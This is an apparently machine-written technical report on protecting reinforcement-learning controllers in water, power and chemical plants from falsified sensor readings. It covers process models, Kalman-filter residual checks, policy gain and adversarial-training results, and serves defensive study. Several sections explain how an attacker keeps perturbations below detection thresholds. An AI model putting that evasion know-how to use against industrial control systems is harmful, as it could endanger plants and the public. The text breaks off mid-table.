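# Physics-based checks and sensor redundancy for learned controllers under false sensor readings

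## Learned controllers and the readings they act on

In water works, power grids and chemical plants, sensors report levels, flows, pressures and voltages, and a controller uses these readings to set how far a valve opens or how fast a pump runs. In most plants the controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. A learned controller, also called a policy, is a neural network that maps sensor readings to control actions. Its only information about the tank or reactor comes from these readings, so an attacker who alters them can make the controller steer the plant as the attacker wants.

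Two kinds of defence check the readings themselves. Physics-based checks compare a reading with what is physically possible in the plant. For example, if an inlet valve has opened, the tank level should rise. Sensor redundancy compares readings with one another, such as those from two level sensors on the same tank. Engineers developed both to catch broken equipment, and neither requires understanding how the neural network works internally.

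### The feedback loop

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a control system as having four parts. The plant is the physical process. Sensors measure it and send a series of readings to the controller, which uses them to compute commands. Actuators, such as pumps, valves and breakers, carry out those commands and change the process. The next readings reflect that change, which closes the loop.

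Because the controller acts on its readings, a false reading can change the physical process as well as mislead a human operator. Urbina and colleagues showed this in a room-sized water treatment testbed, where a simple on/off rule switched an acid pump according to the water's measured pH. When they fed the controller a false high pH, it correctly followed its rule and kept the pump running, which made the water dangerously acidic. This danger doesn't require a neural network, although using one may make it worse.

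Authenticating messages stops anyone from altering a reading on its way through the network, but not all equipment supports it. Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, point out that such protections have not spread widely because field devices have little memory and processing power and stay in service for 15 to 20 years. In a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders, 42% named legacy equipment that they cannot patch as their biggest cybersecurity risk (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026). ("OT" is operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical machinery.) Authentication also does nothing when someone interferes with the sensor itself, because the message is genuine even though the reading in it is wrong.

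A physics-based check can catch both cases because it tests the reported value rather than the message that carries it. It sits next to the controller and uses the readings that arrive and the commands that go out. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) state in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* that a detector in this position has no access to what the sensor really sent or what the actuator really did. If a pump ignores an "off" command, the check can detect this only through later readings. In their design and in that of Urbina and colleagues, the detector runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm. A plant owner can also put the check in line, so that a reading has to pass before the controller acts on it.

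### What makes a controller learned

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, defines machine learning systems as ones that learn from data to make predictions or decisions without explicit programming, and lists reinforcement learning among the techniques. Reinforcement learning usually trains a controller in a simulator. The controller's neural network tries an action, the simulator returns the next readings and a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that lead to higher scores. Engineers typically then freeze the weights and connect the network to the plant, where it computes an action from each new set of readings.

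Replacing a written control rule with a neural network does not change the plant's physics, so a check that sees only readings and commands works the same way for either. This is why findings from a literature built mostly on conventional controllers carry over to learned ones. However, Urbina and colleagues found that the harm a hidden attack can do depends on the control algorithm as well as the detector. Results from a conventional controller therefore show how well a check detects false readings, but not how far a particular neural network will push the plant before the check detects them.

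Neural networks that directly move valves are probably still a minority of industrial AI. CISA's examples of AI in plants are mostly predictive models that spot failing equipment, forecast maintenance or make recommendations to operators. For local controllers, CISA mentions small pre-trained models for jobs such as detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping to a known safe state. It advises limiting active AI control of plant equipment without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay.

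Practice may be moving faster than that advice. The most recent figures come from *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% of organisations use or are piloting AI to automate, optimise or control plant operations. Of the AI systems already in operation, 26% can send data or commands into the control systems, usually through the cloud. For another 26%, respondents did not know whether this was possible.

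These percentages have different bases (the 37% includes pilots, the 26% counts working deployments), so multiplying them would not give a share of all organisations. The survey as reported also has no separate figure for reinforcement-learning controllers. The 37% could include anything from a forecasting tool that suggests a target temperature to a neural network that controls the pumps, and an AI that can write data back does not necessarily control anything.

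The "unsure" answers are the most worrying. One company usually supplies the AI, another hosts it and a third makes the automation equipment, and the survey found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends further checks between the AI and the controller. To know which readings need checking, owners need to map which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Only 11.9% of respondents had formally done so in a vendor-sponsored survey, Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026).

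### A model of the plant, and the residual

To judge whether a reading is plausible, a check needs a process model: equations that predict how the plant's state and readings change under given control actions. The standard form is the linear state-space model, which advances in time steps numbered k:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + v(k)

- x(k) is the state, the list of numbers that describe the plant's true condition at step k, such as the level in each tank.
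- u(k) is the list of control actions, or other known inputs, at that step.
- y(k) is the list of sensor readings.
- A says how the state carries over from one step to the next if nobody does anything.
- B says how much each input changes the state.
- C says which parts of the state each sensor sees.
- w(k) is process noise, everything that moves the plant and is missing from the model.
- v(k) is measurement noise, the random error of the sensors.

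The first equation describes the plant, and the second describes the instruments. Urbina and colleagues note that much of the work on power grids uses only the second equation. That work therefore tests whether readings taken at one moment agree with each other, but not how they follow from the moment before.

Real plants are seldom exactly linear. Acidity, for example, is nonlinear, and the water responds to the acid pump only after a delay. Urbina and colleagues still began with a linear model that included the delay. Errors in such a model become part of w(k), and the check has to tolerate them.

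An attacker's perturbation is the difference between what a sensor measured and what the controller receives. With a(k) for the perturbation, the received reading is y(k) + a(k). The check does not know a(k). It does have a prediction, ŷ(k), which it computes from the state estimate (the best current guess of the plant's true condition) and the latest control actions; a common tool for this is the Kalman filter. The residual is the received reading minus the predicted one:

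r(k) = y(k) + a(k) − ŷ(k)

Every physics-based alarm computes this residual and then tests whether it is too large. Definitions vary slightly. Teixeira and colleagues compute the residual after the new reading has corrected the state estimate, which makes it smaller. This report always uses the prediction made before that correction.

### An example tank

In a hypothetical tank, water flows in at about 10 litres a second, and a learned controller adjusts the outlet pump to keep the level steady. One sensor measures the level, and two flow meters measure the inflow and outflow.

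| Property of the tank | Value | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 2 square metres | 1 litre raises the level 0.5 mm |
| Time between samples | 10 seconds | a surplus of 1 litre a second adds 5 mm per sample |
| Inflow | about 10 litres a second | with the outlet shut, adds 50 mm per sample |
| Level-sensor noise (standard deviation) | 3 mm | equivalent to 6 litres of water |
| Noise on each flow meter (standard deviation) | 0.1 litres a second | 0.5 mm per sample from each meter, 0.7 mm from both together |
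| Margin before overflow | 0.3 metres | room for 600 litres |

The process model is a mass balance, the same one that Ahmed and Zhou use for the first stage of a treatment plant: the volume in a tank changes at the rate water enters minus the rate it leaves. Dividing by the area turns volume into level. For this tank, with the level in millimetres and the flows in litres a second:

level(k+1) = level(k) + 5 × [inflow(k) − outflow(k)]

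In state-space terms, the level is the state, A and C are both 1, and the entries of B are 5 and −5 for the two flows. The 0.7 mm in the table is based on the assumption that the two meters' errors are independent and so sometimes cancel.

Suppose the estimated level is 1,000 mm, the inflow is 10 litres a second and the outflow is 8. The surplus of 2 litres a second should add 10 mm, so the model predicts 1,010 mm. If the sensor reports 1,013 mm, the residual is 3 mm, which is ordinary noise. If the controller receives 970 mm, something is wrong, because the residual is −40 mm, more than thirteen times the sensor's standard deviation.

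This example uses the metered flows as inputs. The owner could use the commanded pump speed for the outflow instead. Metered flows are usually closer to the actual flows, but they are also sensor readings that an attacker may be able to alter.

### Noise, faults and chosen perturbations

A residual of −40 mm shows that the reading and the model disagree, but not why. Teixeira and colleagues represent three possible causes separately in their equations. Noise covers random sensor error and small mismatches between the model and the plant. A fault is an unknown signal from something that has broken or changed, such as a leaking pipe. An attack is a signal that somebody computes from what they know about the system and what they have read from it so far.

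Random noise is the easiest error to handle because it averages out. If the tank's level sensor makes independent errors of 3 mm, the average of 100 readings has an error of only about 0.3 mm. But if the sensor has slipped on its mount and always reads 2 mm low, averaging won't remove the error. An attacker can produce the same constant offset. No test can distinguish the two causes from that residual alone, so in practice the operator has to inspect the equipment.

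The error from a slipped sensor does not depend on the alarm threshold, but an attacker can choose the size, direction and timing of each perturbation. An attacker who knows how much noise the check tolerates can keep the perturbation small enough to pass for noise. A fault detector's record against real faults is therefore a poor guide to its performance against attacks. Faults and attacks can also occur together. Teixeira and colleagues mention an irrigation system in which water was being pumped out while corrupted level readings hid the loss.

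### Access, knowledge and time

Three things determine what an attacker can do with a perturbation, and a plant owner protects each one differently.

**Access** is an attacker's ability to reach the readings. Teixeira and colleagues distinguish the ability to read data from the ability to alter it. Reading alone cannot disturb the plant, although it may help prepare an attack that does. An attacker may have either kind of access to some channels but not others. One who can alter the example tank's level reading may have no access to either flow meter, which leaves two unaltered readings for the mass balance.

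**Knowledge** covers the process model, the controller and the detector. An attacker may know one without knowing the others. Someone with the tank's dimensions can predict its level, but cannot predict how the learned controller will respond to a given reading without the policy. Some attacks need no model. In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back later, which requires access to the data but no understanding of it. What Teixeira and colleagues call a covert attack requires full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector.

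Outsiders may have this knowledge. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that the industrial security company Dragos found several state-aligned groups that began mapping control loops during 2025. They collected configuration files, alarm files and other details of how a process works. CISA warns that such engineering data stays valuable to attackers for a long time.

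An attacker who stays longer learns more by gathering more data, and also gives small errors time to do large damage. Urbina and colleagues base their whole analysis on an attacker who moves the plant to an unsafe state over a long period while closely imitating its expected behaviour.

The problem changes with the time available, as the example tank shows. With the outlet shut and full inflow, the 0.3 m margin fills in 60 seconds, or six samples. With a surplus of inflow over outflow of 1 litre a second, it fills in ten minutes. A surplus of 0.1 litres a second, no bigger than the noise on a single flow meter, raises the level by half a millimetre per sample and still fills the margin in an hour and forty minutes.

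## Small perturbations that change a learned controller's action

In the example tank, the damage a 2 mm error in the level reading can cause depends on how sharply the policy changes the pump speed in response.

### Local gain

A policy's local gain is the change in its action per unit of change in a reading, measured around the current readings. With one reading and one action, it is the slope of the curve that relates them. With many, it is a table of slopes called the Jacobian, J, with one entry for each pair of reading and action. For a small perturbation a:

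change in action ≈ J × a

Where a learned controller's action has a steep slope with respect to the sensor reading, a perturbation smaller than the sensor's noise can change the action a lot. Training does not discourage steep slopes unless the engineer adds a penalty for them. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports that even slight observation noise can make real robots take extreme actions and then oscillate or lose control.

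Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the speed at which an action changes into two parts. The first is the response to real movement of the system, which the controller is meant to produce. The second is the response to errors in the readings, which is at most the size of the Jacobian times the speed at which the errors change. An owner has little influence over the errors but can compute the Jacobian from the network's weights.

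Random noise is a poor test of this gain because random errors in different sensors partly cancel. A policy can run steadily through months of ordinary noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker who makes small, coordinated changes to its readings. Suppose a policy reads 100 sensors and its action shifts by one unit for each unit of error in any of them. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 typically shift the action by 10, the square root of 100. An attacker who changes every reading by 1 and chooses the signs can shift it by 100.

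*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) reports tests on a learned battery controller with 31 inputs in a simulated building. Random noise had to be almost ten times as large as a deliberately chosen perturbation to change the controller's action as often.

The gain also varies with the input. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) distinguishes a local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change within one neighbourhood of inputs, from a global one, which applies to all inputs. The average gain in normal operation may be far below both.

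### Decision boundaries

Some policies choose from a list of actions, such as pump off, half speed and full speed. The network computes a score for each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. Most small changes in the readings don't change the action. But if half speed scores 5.01 and full speed scores 5.00, any perturbation that raises the score for full speed by more than 0.01 relative to the score for half speed switches the pump from half speed to full speed.

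The battery controller of Broda-Milian and colleagues chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging. Small perturbations changed about 99% of its actions, probably because it often gave neighbouring levels nearly the same score.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement learning usually treats control as a Markov decision process. In each state s the controller takes an action a, the plant moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the controller receives a reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary, a function ν that replaces the true state s with an altered state ν(s). At each step:

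- the policy π chooses its action from the altered state, with probabilities π(a|ν(s));
- the plant moves from the true state, with probabilities p(s′|s, a).

In a state-adversarial Markov decision process, the adversary may present any altered state from a set B(s) when the true state is s. For the tank, B(s) might contain every level within 2 mm of the true one.

In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, a policy that is optimal with true readings gets no reward once an adversary misreports the states, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. They also prove that, under such an adversary, some problems have no policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state.

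Their main guarantee limits how much expected reward the adversary can take away:

largest loss ≤ α × D, with α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R

D is the largest distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and for any altered state in B(s). It ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. R is the largest absolute reward in a single step. The discount factor γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present step's.

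The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800 × R. Total discounted reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so the adversary can never reduce it by more than 200R, and the formula adds information only if D is below about 1%. Worse, for a frozen policy that always gives the same action for the same readings, D jumps to 1 as soon as the action changes. The theorem is a good reason to train policies whose actions change little under perturbation, but a plant owner can't use the bound as a safety margin.

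This framework also has no detector. B(s) limits each altered reading separately, without requiring it to follow from the previous one. A physics-based check adds that requirement, but attackers can sometimes meet it even with large perturbations. For controllers that take camera images, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, defeated defences built for small perturbations by using altered images that fitted the preceding ones.

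### A 2 mm error in the tank

Suppose the tank is at its target level of 1,000 mm, with inflow and outflow both at 10 litres a second. Near this level, the policy raises pump speed by 20 percentage points for each millimetre the level reading rises, and each point adds 0.1 litres a second of outflow. An attacker makes the level read 2 mm low, which is less than the sensor's 3 mm standard deviation.

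The policy responds as if the tank were low and cuts the pump speed by 40 points. Outflow falls by 4 litres a second, and over the next ten seconds the true level rises by 20 mm. The table leaves out noise and starts from a correct state estimate.

| Sample | True level | Level received | Level predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, reading 2 mm low | 1,000 mm | 998 mm | 1,000 mm | −2 mm |
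| Second, reading still 2 mm low | 1,020 mm | 1,018 mm | 1,020 mm | −2 mm |
| Second, reading altered to hide the rise | 1,020 mm | 998 mm | 1,020 mm | −22 mm |

With a constant error of 2 mm, the residual stays at 2 mm even though the water level rises by 20 mm. The outflow meter registers the drop to 6 litres a second, so the mass balance predicts the 20 mm rise. The check tests only whether the readings fit the controller's actions, and they do, because the plant carried out those actions. It doesn't test whether the policy was sensible to cut the pump by 40 points.

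If the policy had a gain this high over its whole range, tests before start-up would reveal it. Sensor noise alone would swing the pump by 60 points, and any gain above 4 points per millimetre would make each correction in this tank overshoot by more than the error it was correcting. However, the tests could easily miss a high gain confined to a narrow range of readings that the plant seldom produces.

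### From a changed action to lasting harm

The water rises 20 mm, and it would take fifteen such rises in a row to use up the tank's 300 mm margin. At the second sample, the policy receives a reading of 1,018 mm. If it responds sensibly to a high level, it speeds up the pump and removes the extra water.

The building experiment shows that a controller can keep more than half of its electricity savings even when perturbations change nearly all of its actions. Broda-Milian and colleagues measured electricity consumption on an index where 1 is the same building without a learned controller. The controller scored 0.88 with true readings and between 0.91 and 0.93 when perturbations changed 99% of its actions. Most of the changed actions differed only slightly from the original ones, such as charging the battery a little faster.

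Steering the controller to the worst available action at every step could more than triple consumption, to 3.27. This took perturbations about ten times as large, which made temperature readings wrong by several degrees each time. Anyone looking at the data would notice errors of that size.

A check therefore helps only if the smallest perturbation that causes harm is larger than the largest one the threshold lets through, which depends on the policy as well as the check. Suppose the tank's threshold is 9 mm (the choice depends mostly on how many false alarms the operators can tolerate). If the attacker has to hide the rising level to keep the pump slow, this takes a 22 mm perturbation at the second sample, which trips the alarm. But if the policy has further steep stretches at 1,020 mm, 1,040 mm and so on up to the rim, a 2 mm perturbation is enough at each of them and does not trip the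 alarm.

An owner can estimate which side of the line a plant is on by multiplying two gains. If L_policy is the largest change in action per unit of change in the readings, and L_plant is the largest change in the plant per unit of action over one step, then a perturbation a moves the plant off course in that step by at most:

L_plant × L_policy × size of a

For the tank, this is 0.5 mm per point × 20 points per mm × 2 mm, or 20 mm. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) used this product in a safety calculation for a learned heating and cooling controller in a simulated eight-zone building. They computed the policy's constant from the network's weights and estimated the building's constants from simulated data. The comfort band was 20 to 26 °C, or 3 °C on either side of its middle. From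 that 3 °C they subtracted their bound on the error in one predicted step, about 1 °C, and certified the policy with the remaining 2.003 °C as its margin.

The method is more convincing than the result. Constants estimated from data are only the largest values observed, so the true ones may be larger. The same policy also had at least one zone outside the comfort band in 15.4% of the time steps of a simulated year, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that it never leaves the band. The calculation also assumes true readings. To cover false ones, an owner would have to add the product above for the largest perturbation that passes the check.

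### Experiments on perturbed controllers

The largest recent effect in a plant-like system was in a simulated power grid. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a policy on a test grid with 123 buses, the points where lines, loads and generators connect. The policy set inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour. They then changed the voltage readings by up to 10% of the nominal voltage, assuming the attacker knew the policy's weights.

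Over 50 simulated days, the attack increased voltage violations (a bus straying more than 5% from nominal) from 650 to 5,437, or from 0.54 to 4.53 per hourly step. A cruder attack of the same maximum size caused 3,000 violations. The controller's reward was −7.11 with true readings, −19.96 under the first attack and −23.34 under the cruder one, so reward alone would make the less dangerous attack look worse.

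These perturbations were not small compared with those on the tank. A change of 0.1 is twice the deviation that the grid permits. Chung and Zhang give no figure for meter noise and ran no detector, so the experiment doesn't show whether a check would catch an attack of this strength. Because the power-flow equations relate the voltages on a grid to one another, a check would have had many readings to compare.

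Controllers trained to respect safety limits are still vulnerable to small perturbations of their sensor readings. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five controllers for simulated cars and drones, all trained under explicit safety constraints. The attacker had no access to the controllers' weights, but had 20 recorded episodes of normal, safe operation for each controller and could practice in a matching simulator. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation size, the attack caused more safety violations than any other tested method with the same access. Chemical plants differ from vehicles, but they also keep long records of normal operation, the kind of data this attack used.

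Broda-Milian and colleagues tested whether perturbations could be detected and compared two kinds of controller in the same building. The perturbations below changed readings by at most 0.05, and most of those readings ranged from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Controller with 20 fixed actions | Controller with continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption index, true readings | 0.88 | about the same |
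| Index, perturbations that push for any change in action | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| Index, perturbations that push for a reversal of charging and discharging | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Share of decisions reversed by the second kind | 26.1% | 95.7% |

Small perturbations more than erased the savings from the controller with continuous actions. Limiting the controller to a fixed set of actions made it much harder to manipulate and barely reduced its normal performance, so an owner who can accept stepped pump speeds may get some protection this way.

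For the detection test, they reduced the perturbations to 0.03 or less and left some readings unaltered. The continuous controller's index still rose by 0.085, compared with 0.025 for the controller with fixed actions. They then used a statistical test to compare the altered readings with the true ones. The test found no difference between the values themselves, but it clearly separated the two sets when applied to the changes from each reading to the next. The attack method computed each perturbation independently of the previous one, so the errors jumped between samples in a way that real weather and demand do not.

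This is encouraging for checks that predict each reading from the last, but the test compared a whole simulated year of altered readings with the true ones, which no plant could do. Of the individual step-to-step changes, 97.6% stayed within the normal range, so an alarm on single changes would have missed nearly all of them. An attacker who knows the process model can also choose perturbations that are consistent from one step to the next.

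### Smoother policies and adversarial training

Engineers can also make the policy less sensitive to sensor errors, which raises the smallest harmful perturbation. If the tank's policy had a gain of 2 points per millimetre instead of 20, a 2 mm error would raise the level by 2 mm in one step. To cause the original 20 mm rise, the attacker would need a 20 mm error, well above the 9 mm threshold.

The usual way to lower the gain is to penalize the policy during training when its actions differ too much between similar readings. This can reduce performance, because a policy that responds weakly to a false 2 mm change also responds weakly to a real one. The size of the reduction depends on the method. Ahn and colleagues compared several methods on simulated robot tasks with accurate observations. With one common training algorithm, a method that limits the gain in every direction lowered the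 average score on a pendulum task from −217.7 to −671.4, but it did no harm on the same task with another algorithm.

Their own method penalises only the change in action between one time step and the next, and it strengthens the penalty gradually. On a walking task, it raised the score from 3,510 to 4,071 and cut a measure of jerkiness from 1.68 to 0.41. They prove that this penalty also limits how much actions differ between states that can lead to the same next state. But the limit applies only on average, so the action could still change sharply with small changes in state in regions the plant rarely visits. A deliberately chosen perturbation might move the reading into such a region even when random noise does not.

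A second weakness is that a smooth controller can still choose a course that leaves little room for mistakes. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, illustrate this with a valley that has two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather but dangerous in fog, however smoothly one walks. For the tank, the wide bridge corresponds to a lower target level, which stores less water but leaves more room for mistakes.

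A policy can learn such choices through adversarial training, in which it is trained on altered readings. After this training, Chung and Zhang's grid controller had no violations under the attack that had previously caused 5,437, and its reward with true readings improved slightly, from −7.11 to −6.73. A version trained on the cruder attack still had 257 violations under the stronger one.

Other results are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that simply adding altered states to the training data often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. Fan and colleagues got inconsistent protection from adversarial training, and better results from a penalty like the one Zhang and colleagues proposed. Broda-Milian and colleagues trained the building's controller in alternation with a learned adversary. Its performance fell less under every attack, but it used so much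 more electricity in normal operation that they advise against the method there, though they think it could make sense for a hydroelectric plant. Nakanishi and colleagues report that alternating training also doubles the simulated experience needed.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each group trained and tested. Chung and Zhang introduced altered readings only after the first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes, because strong perturbations at the start made learning unstable. They also tested with the same maximum perturbation as in training, 0.1, so their result of zero violations covers only perturbations up to that size. In a plant with a physics-based check, a natural choice for that maximum is the largest perturbation that the threshold lets through, since the check should catch anything larger.

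## Predicting the next reading from a process model

The largest perturbation that a threshold lets through depends on how accurately the check predicts true readings. If predictions for the example tank usually miss by about 3 mm, the owner can set the threshold near 9 mm. If they miss by 30 mm, the threshold has to be about ten times higher, and an attacker can shift the reading ten times as far without being detected.

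### One cycle of the predictor

At every sample, the predictor goes through the same four steps:

1. It takes the last state estimate and the command that the controller sent.
2. It puts both into the process model to predict the next reading.
3. When the reading arrives, it subtracts the prediction to get the residual.
4. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading.

In the earlier tank example, the prediction was 1,010 mm and the reading was 1,013 mm. Correcting by 21% of the 3 mm residual moves the estimate to 1,010.6 mm, and the next prediction starts from that value.

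Without the last step, flow-meter errors would add up indefinitely. Random errors of 0.7 mm per sample would grow to about 22 mm after 1,000 samples, or less than three hours. A constant meter error of 0.1 litres a second would put the prediction off by half a metre in the same time.

In the notation of the state-space model, the whole cycle is one equation:

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + L × r(k)

Here x̂(k) is the state estimate before reading k arrives, and the predicted reading in the residual r(k) is Cx̂(k). The gain L sets how far the residual moves the estimate. When an engineer picks L directly, the predictor is called a Luenberger observer. The main requirement is that errors in the estimate decay toward zero. In the tank, each cycle multiplies an old error by 1 − L, so a gain of 0.21 leaves 79% of it.

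### The Kalman filter and its gain

A Kalman filter has the same structure but computes the gain from the noise. It needs two more inputs, the variance of the process noise, W, and the variance of the sensor noise, V. (With several states or sensors, these are covariance matrices.) It also tracks P, the variance of its own estimation error:

- Predict: P⁻ = APAᵀ + W. The prediction is less certain than the last estimate because the plant has moved in the meantime.
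- Gain: K = P⁻Cᵀ(CP⁻Cᵀ + V)⁻¹.
- Update: the new estimate is the predicted state plus K times the residual, and its variance is P = (I − KC)P⁻.

For a single level and a single sensor, the gain is P⁻/(P⁻ + V). It weighs the uncertainty of the prediction against the uncertainty of the sensor. A poor model or a precise sensor pushes the gain towards 1, and the estimate then follows the readings. A good model or a noisy sensor pushes it towards 0. (The L of the single equation is A times K, which in the tank is just K.)

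The tank's process noise comes from the two flow meters, 0.7 mm per sample, so W is about 0.5 square millimetres. The level sensor's 3 mm gives V = 9. After a few samples, each reading removes as much uncertainty as the flow meters add, and P⁻ stops changing. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give the general equation for this steady state. For the tank it reduces to:

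(P⁻)² = W × (P⁻ + V), so P⁻ ≈ 2.39

The steady gain is 2.39/11.39, or about 0.21. The residual's variance is P⁻ + V = 11.39, so its standard deviation is about 3.4 mm. Even a perfect model would only reduce that to 3 mm, so an owner who wants a tighter check on this tank should buy a better level sensor before paying for a better model.

The model can use the commanded pump speed instead of the outflow meter. If the true outflow typically differs by 0.5 litres a second from what the command should produce, W rises to 6.5, the gain to 0.56 and the residual's standard deviation to 4.5 mm. The substitution may still be worthwhile if an attacker can alter the outflow meter but not the record of commands.

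As Murguia and Ruths note, the Kalman filter gives the smallest average squared error when the noise is Gaussian, and is the best linear estimator otherwise. Neither guarantee covers a perturbation that someone has chosen. If the level reading suddenly becomes 20 mm too low and stays there, the first residual is −20 mm, but the filter then corrects its estimate towards the false value. By the fifth sample the residual is about −8 mm, inside a 9 mm threshold. A check that missed the first few samples would see very little afterwards. (The same correction applies to the constant 2 mm error, whose second residual comes to about −1.6 mm rather than −2 mm.)

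A lower gain keeps a false offset visible for longer, at a price:

| Gain | Residual's standard deviation | Share of a constant false offset still in the residual after ten corrections | Lasting residual from a flow-meter error of 0.1 litres a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.8 mm | 60% | 10 mm |
| 0.21 | 3.4 mm | 10% | 2.4 mm |
| 1 | 4.3 mm | 0% | 0.5 mm |

With a gain of 0.05, a flow meter that is off by 1% of normal flow would set off the alarm more than half the time. An owner can therefore choose a gain below the Kalman value only if the process model is very accurate.

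### Nonlinear plants

Water drains through an opening in the bottom of a tank at a rate proportional to the square root of the water level. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais, 2019) uses this relation to model two connected tanks. If the level quadruples, the outflow doubles. A linear model that matches the outflow and its slope at the lower level would predict two and a half times the original outflow.

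The extended Kalman filter handles a nonlinear process by predicting from its full equations. At each sample, it also recomputes A and C as the slopes of those equations at the current estimate and uses them to calculate the gain. This works while the estimate is close to the true state. If the estimate is far off, the slopes are wrong and the corrections can make it worse. An attacker who shifts the estimate therefore also changes where the filter computes the slopes.

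Chamanbaz and colleagues use a controller that plans several steps ahead, and they compare each sensor reading with the reading predicted in the plan, so they don't need a separate observer. This check wouldn't work for most learned controllers, which output only the next action and don't predict its result.

### Where the process model comes from

Setting up the filter is easier than getting a model, because the filter's equations are the same for every linear plant. Plant owners have four main ways to get a model.

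| Source of the model | What it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First principles | Dimensions, design documents, an engineer's time | Omits leaks, delays or chemistry that nobody wrote down |
| Linear state-space model identified from data | Records of commands and readings together | Fails away from the conditions in the records |
| Autoregressive model of one signal | Past values of that signal | Cannot anticipate a change that the controller has just ordered |
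| Learned nonlinear model | Large records that cover the whole operating range | Gives confident but wrong predictions where data were thin |

First-principles models work best for tanks. Ahmed and Zhou take the tank's cross-section from the design documents, and Urbina and colleagues considered the resulting water balance so accurate that they tested no alternative for the water level. A whole plant is much harder to model. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report in *GeCos Replacing Experts* that experts from Singapore's public water utility spent months trying to model SWaT, a six-stage water treatment testbed, without success. Models built by hand also tend to be incomplete; for example, one that covers only the water flows would miss an attack on the chemistry.

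Wolsing and colleagues automated the work. Their system, GeCo, predicts each sensor's next value from its current value and a small combination of other readings and commands. It tries out combinations that add or multiply these inputs, fits each one to historical data by least squares, and keeps the one with the smallest error. For a tank in SWaT it found:

next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

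The fit recovered the mass balance without being given it. A litre flowing in should raise the level as much as a litre flowing out lowers it, and the two fitted coefficients agree to within 3%. An engineer can check such a model by eye, which is hard to do with a neural network.

Autoregressive models, which predict a signal as a weighted sum of its own recent values, are popular because they need no knowledge of the plant. Urbina and colleagues tried them on traffic from a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers, where nobody had mapped which signals were related. Only 3.2% of the signals varied continuously. Adding a closely correlated signal to the model gave an attacker less room to falsify readings undetected than modeling a single signal did, if the attacker could alter only one of the two.

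Leaving available commands out of the model lets a hidden attack cause larger deviations. In a simulation of power-grid frequency by the same group, a linear state-space model limited these deviations to about a tenth of those under an autoregressive model. That attack was on the actuators, so the ratio may be different for false sensor readings. The autoregressive model should still do worse, because it doesn't use commands and so can't account for a valve that has just opened.

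The predict-and-correct cycle can also be used with learned nonlinear models. In *Time Series Anomaly Detection for Cyber-physical Systems via Neural System Identification* (2021), Feng and Tian train a neural network to supply the state-space equations, then run a Bayesian filter, a generalisation of the Kalman filter, on them. In *PIA* (2026), a language model proposes physical relations, for example that a pump's flow must be zero when the pump is off, and least squares fits the coefficients to normal data. The language model is used only at the design stage, so the running check consists of ordinary equations. The design tools also list the signals that no equation covers, which a plant owner would want to know however the model was produced.

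### How much time a better model bought in the pH experiment

The pH stage of SWaT was a harder case than a tank because its chemistry is nonlinear and its response is delayed. Urbina and colleagues first tried crude false readings, which a very simple linear model detected. They then assumed an attacker who knew the process model, the test and its threshold, and who lowered the pH as fast as possible without raising an alarm. Water with a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes, the pipes and the sensor probes.

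The comparison covered three models, all with a stateful test. A model's order loosely measures how much detail about the process the model carries from one step to the next.

| Model | Time the attacker needs to push the pH below 5 |
|---|---|
| Linear state-space, order 20 | under 3 minutes |
| Nonlinear, order 50 | under 3 minutes |
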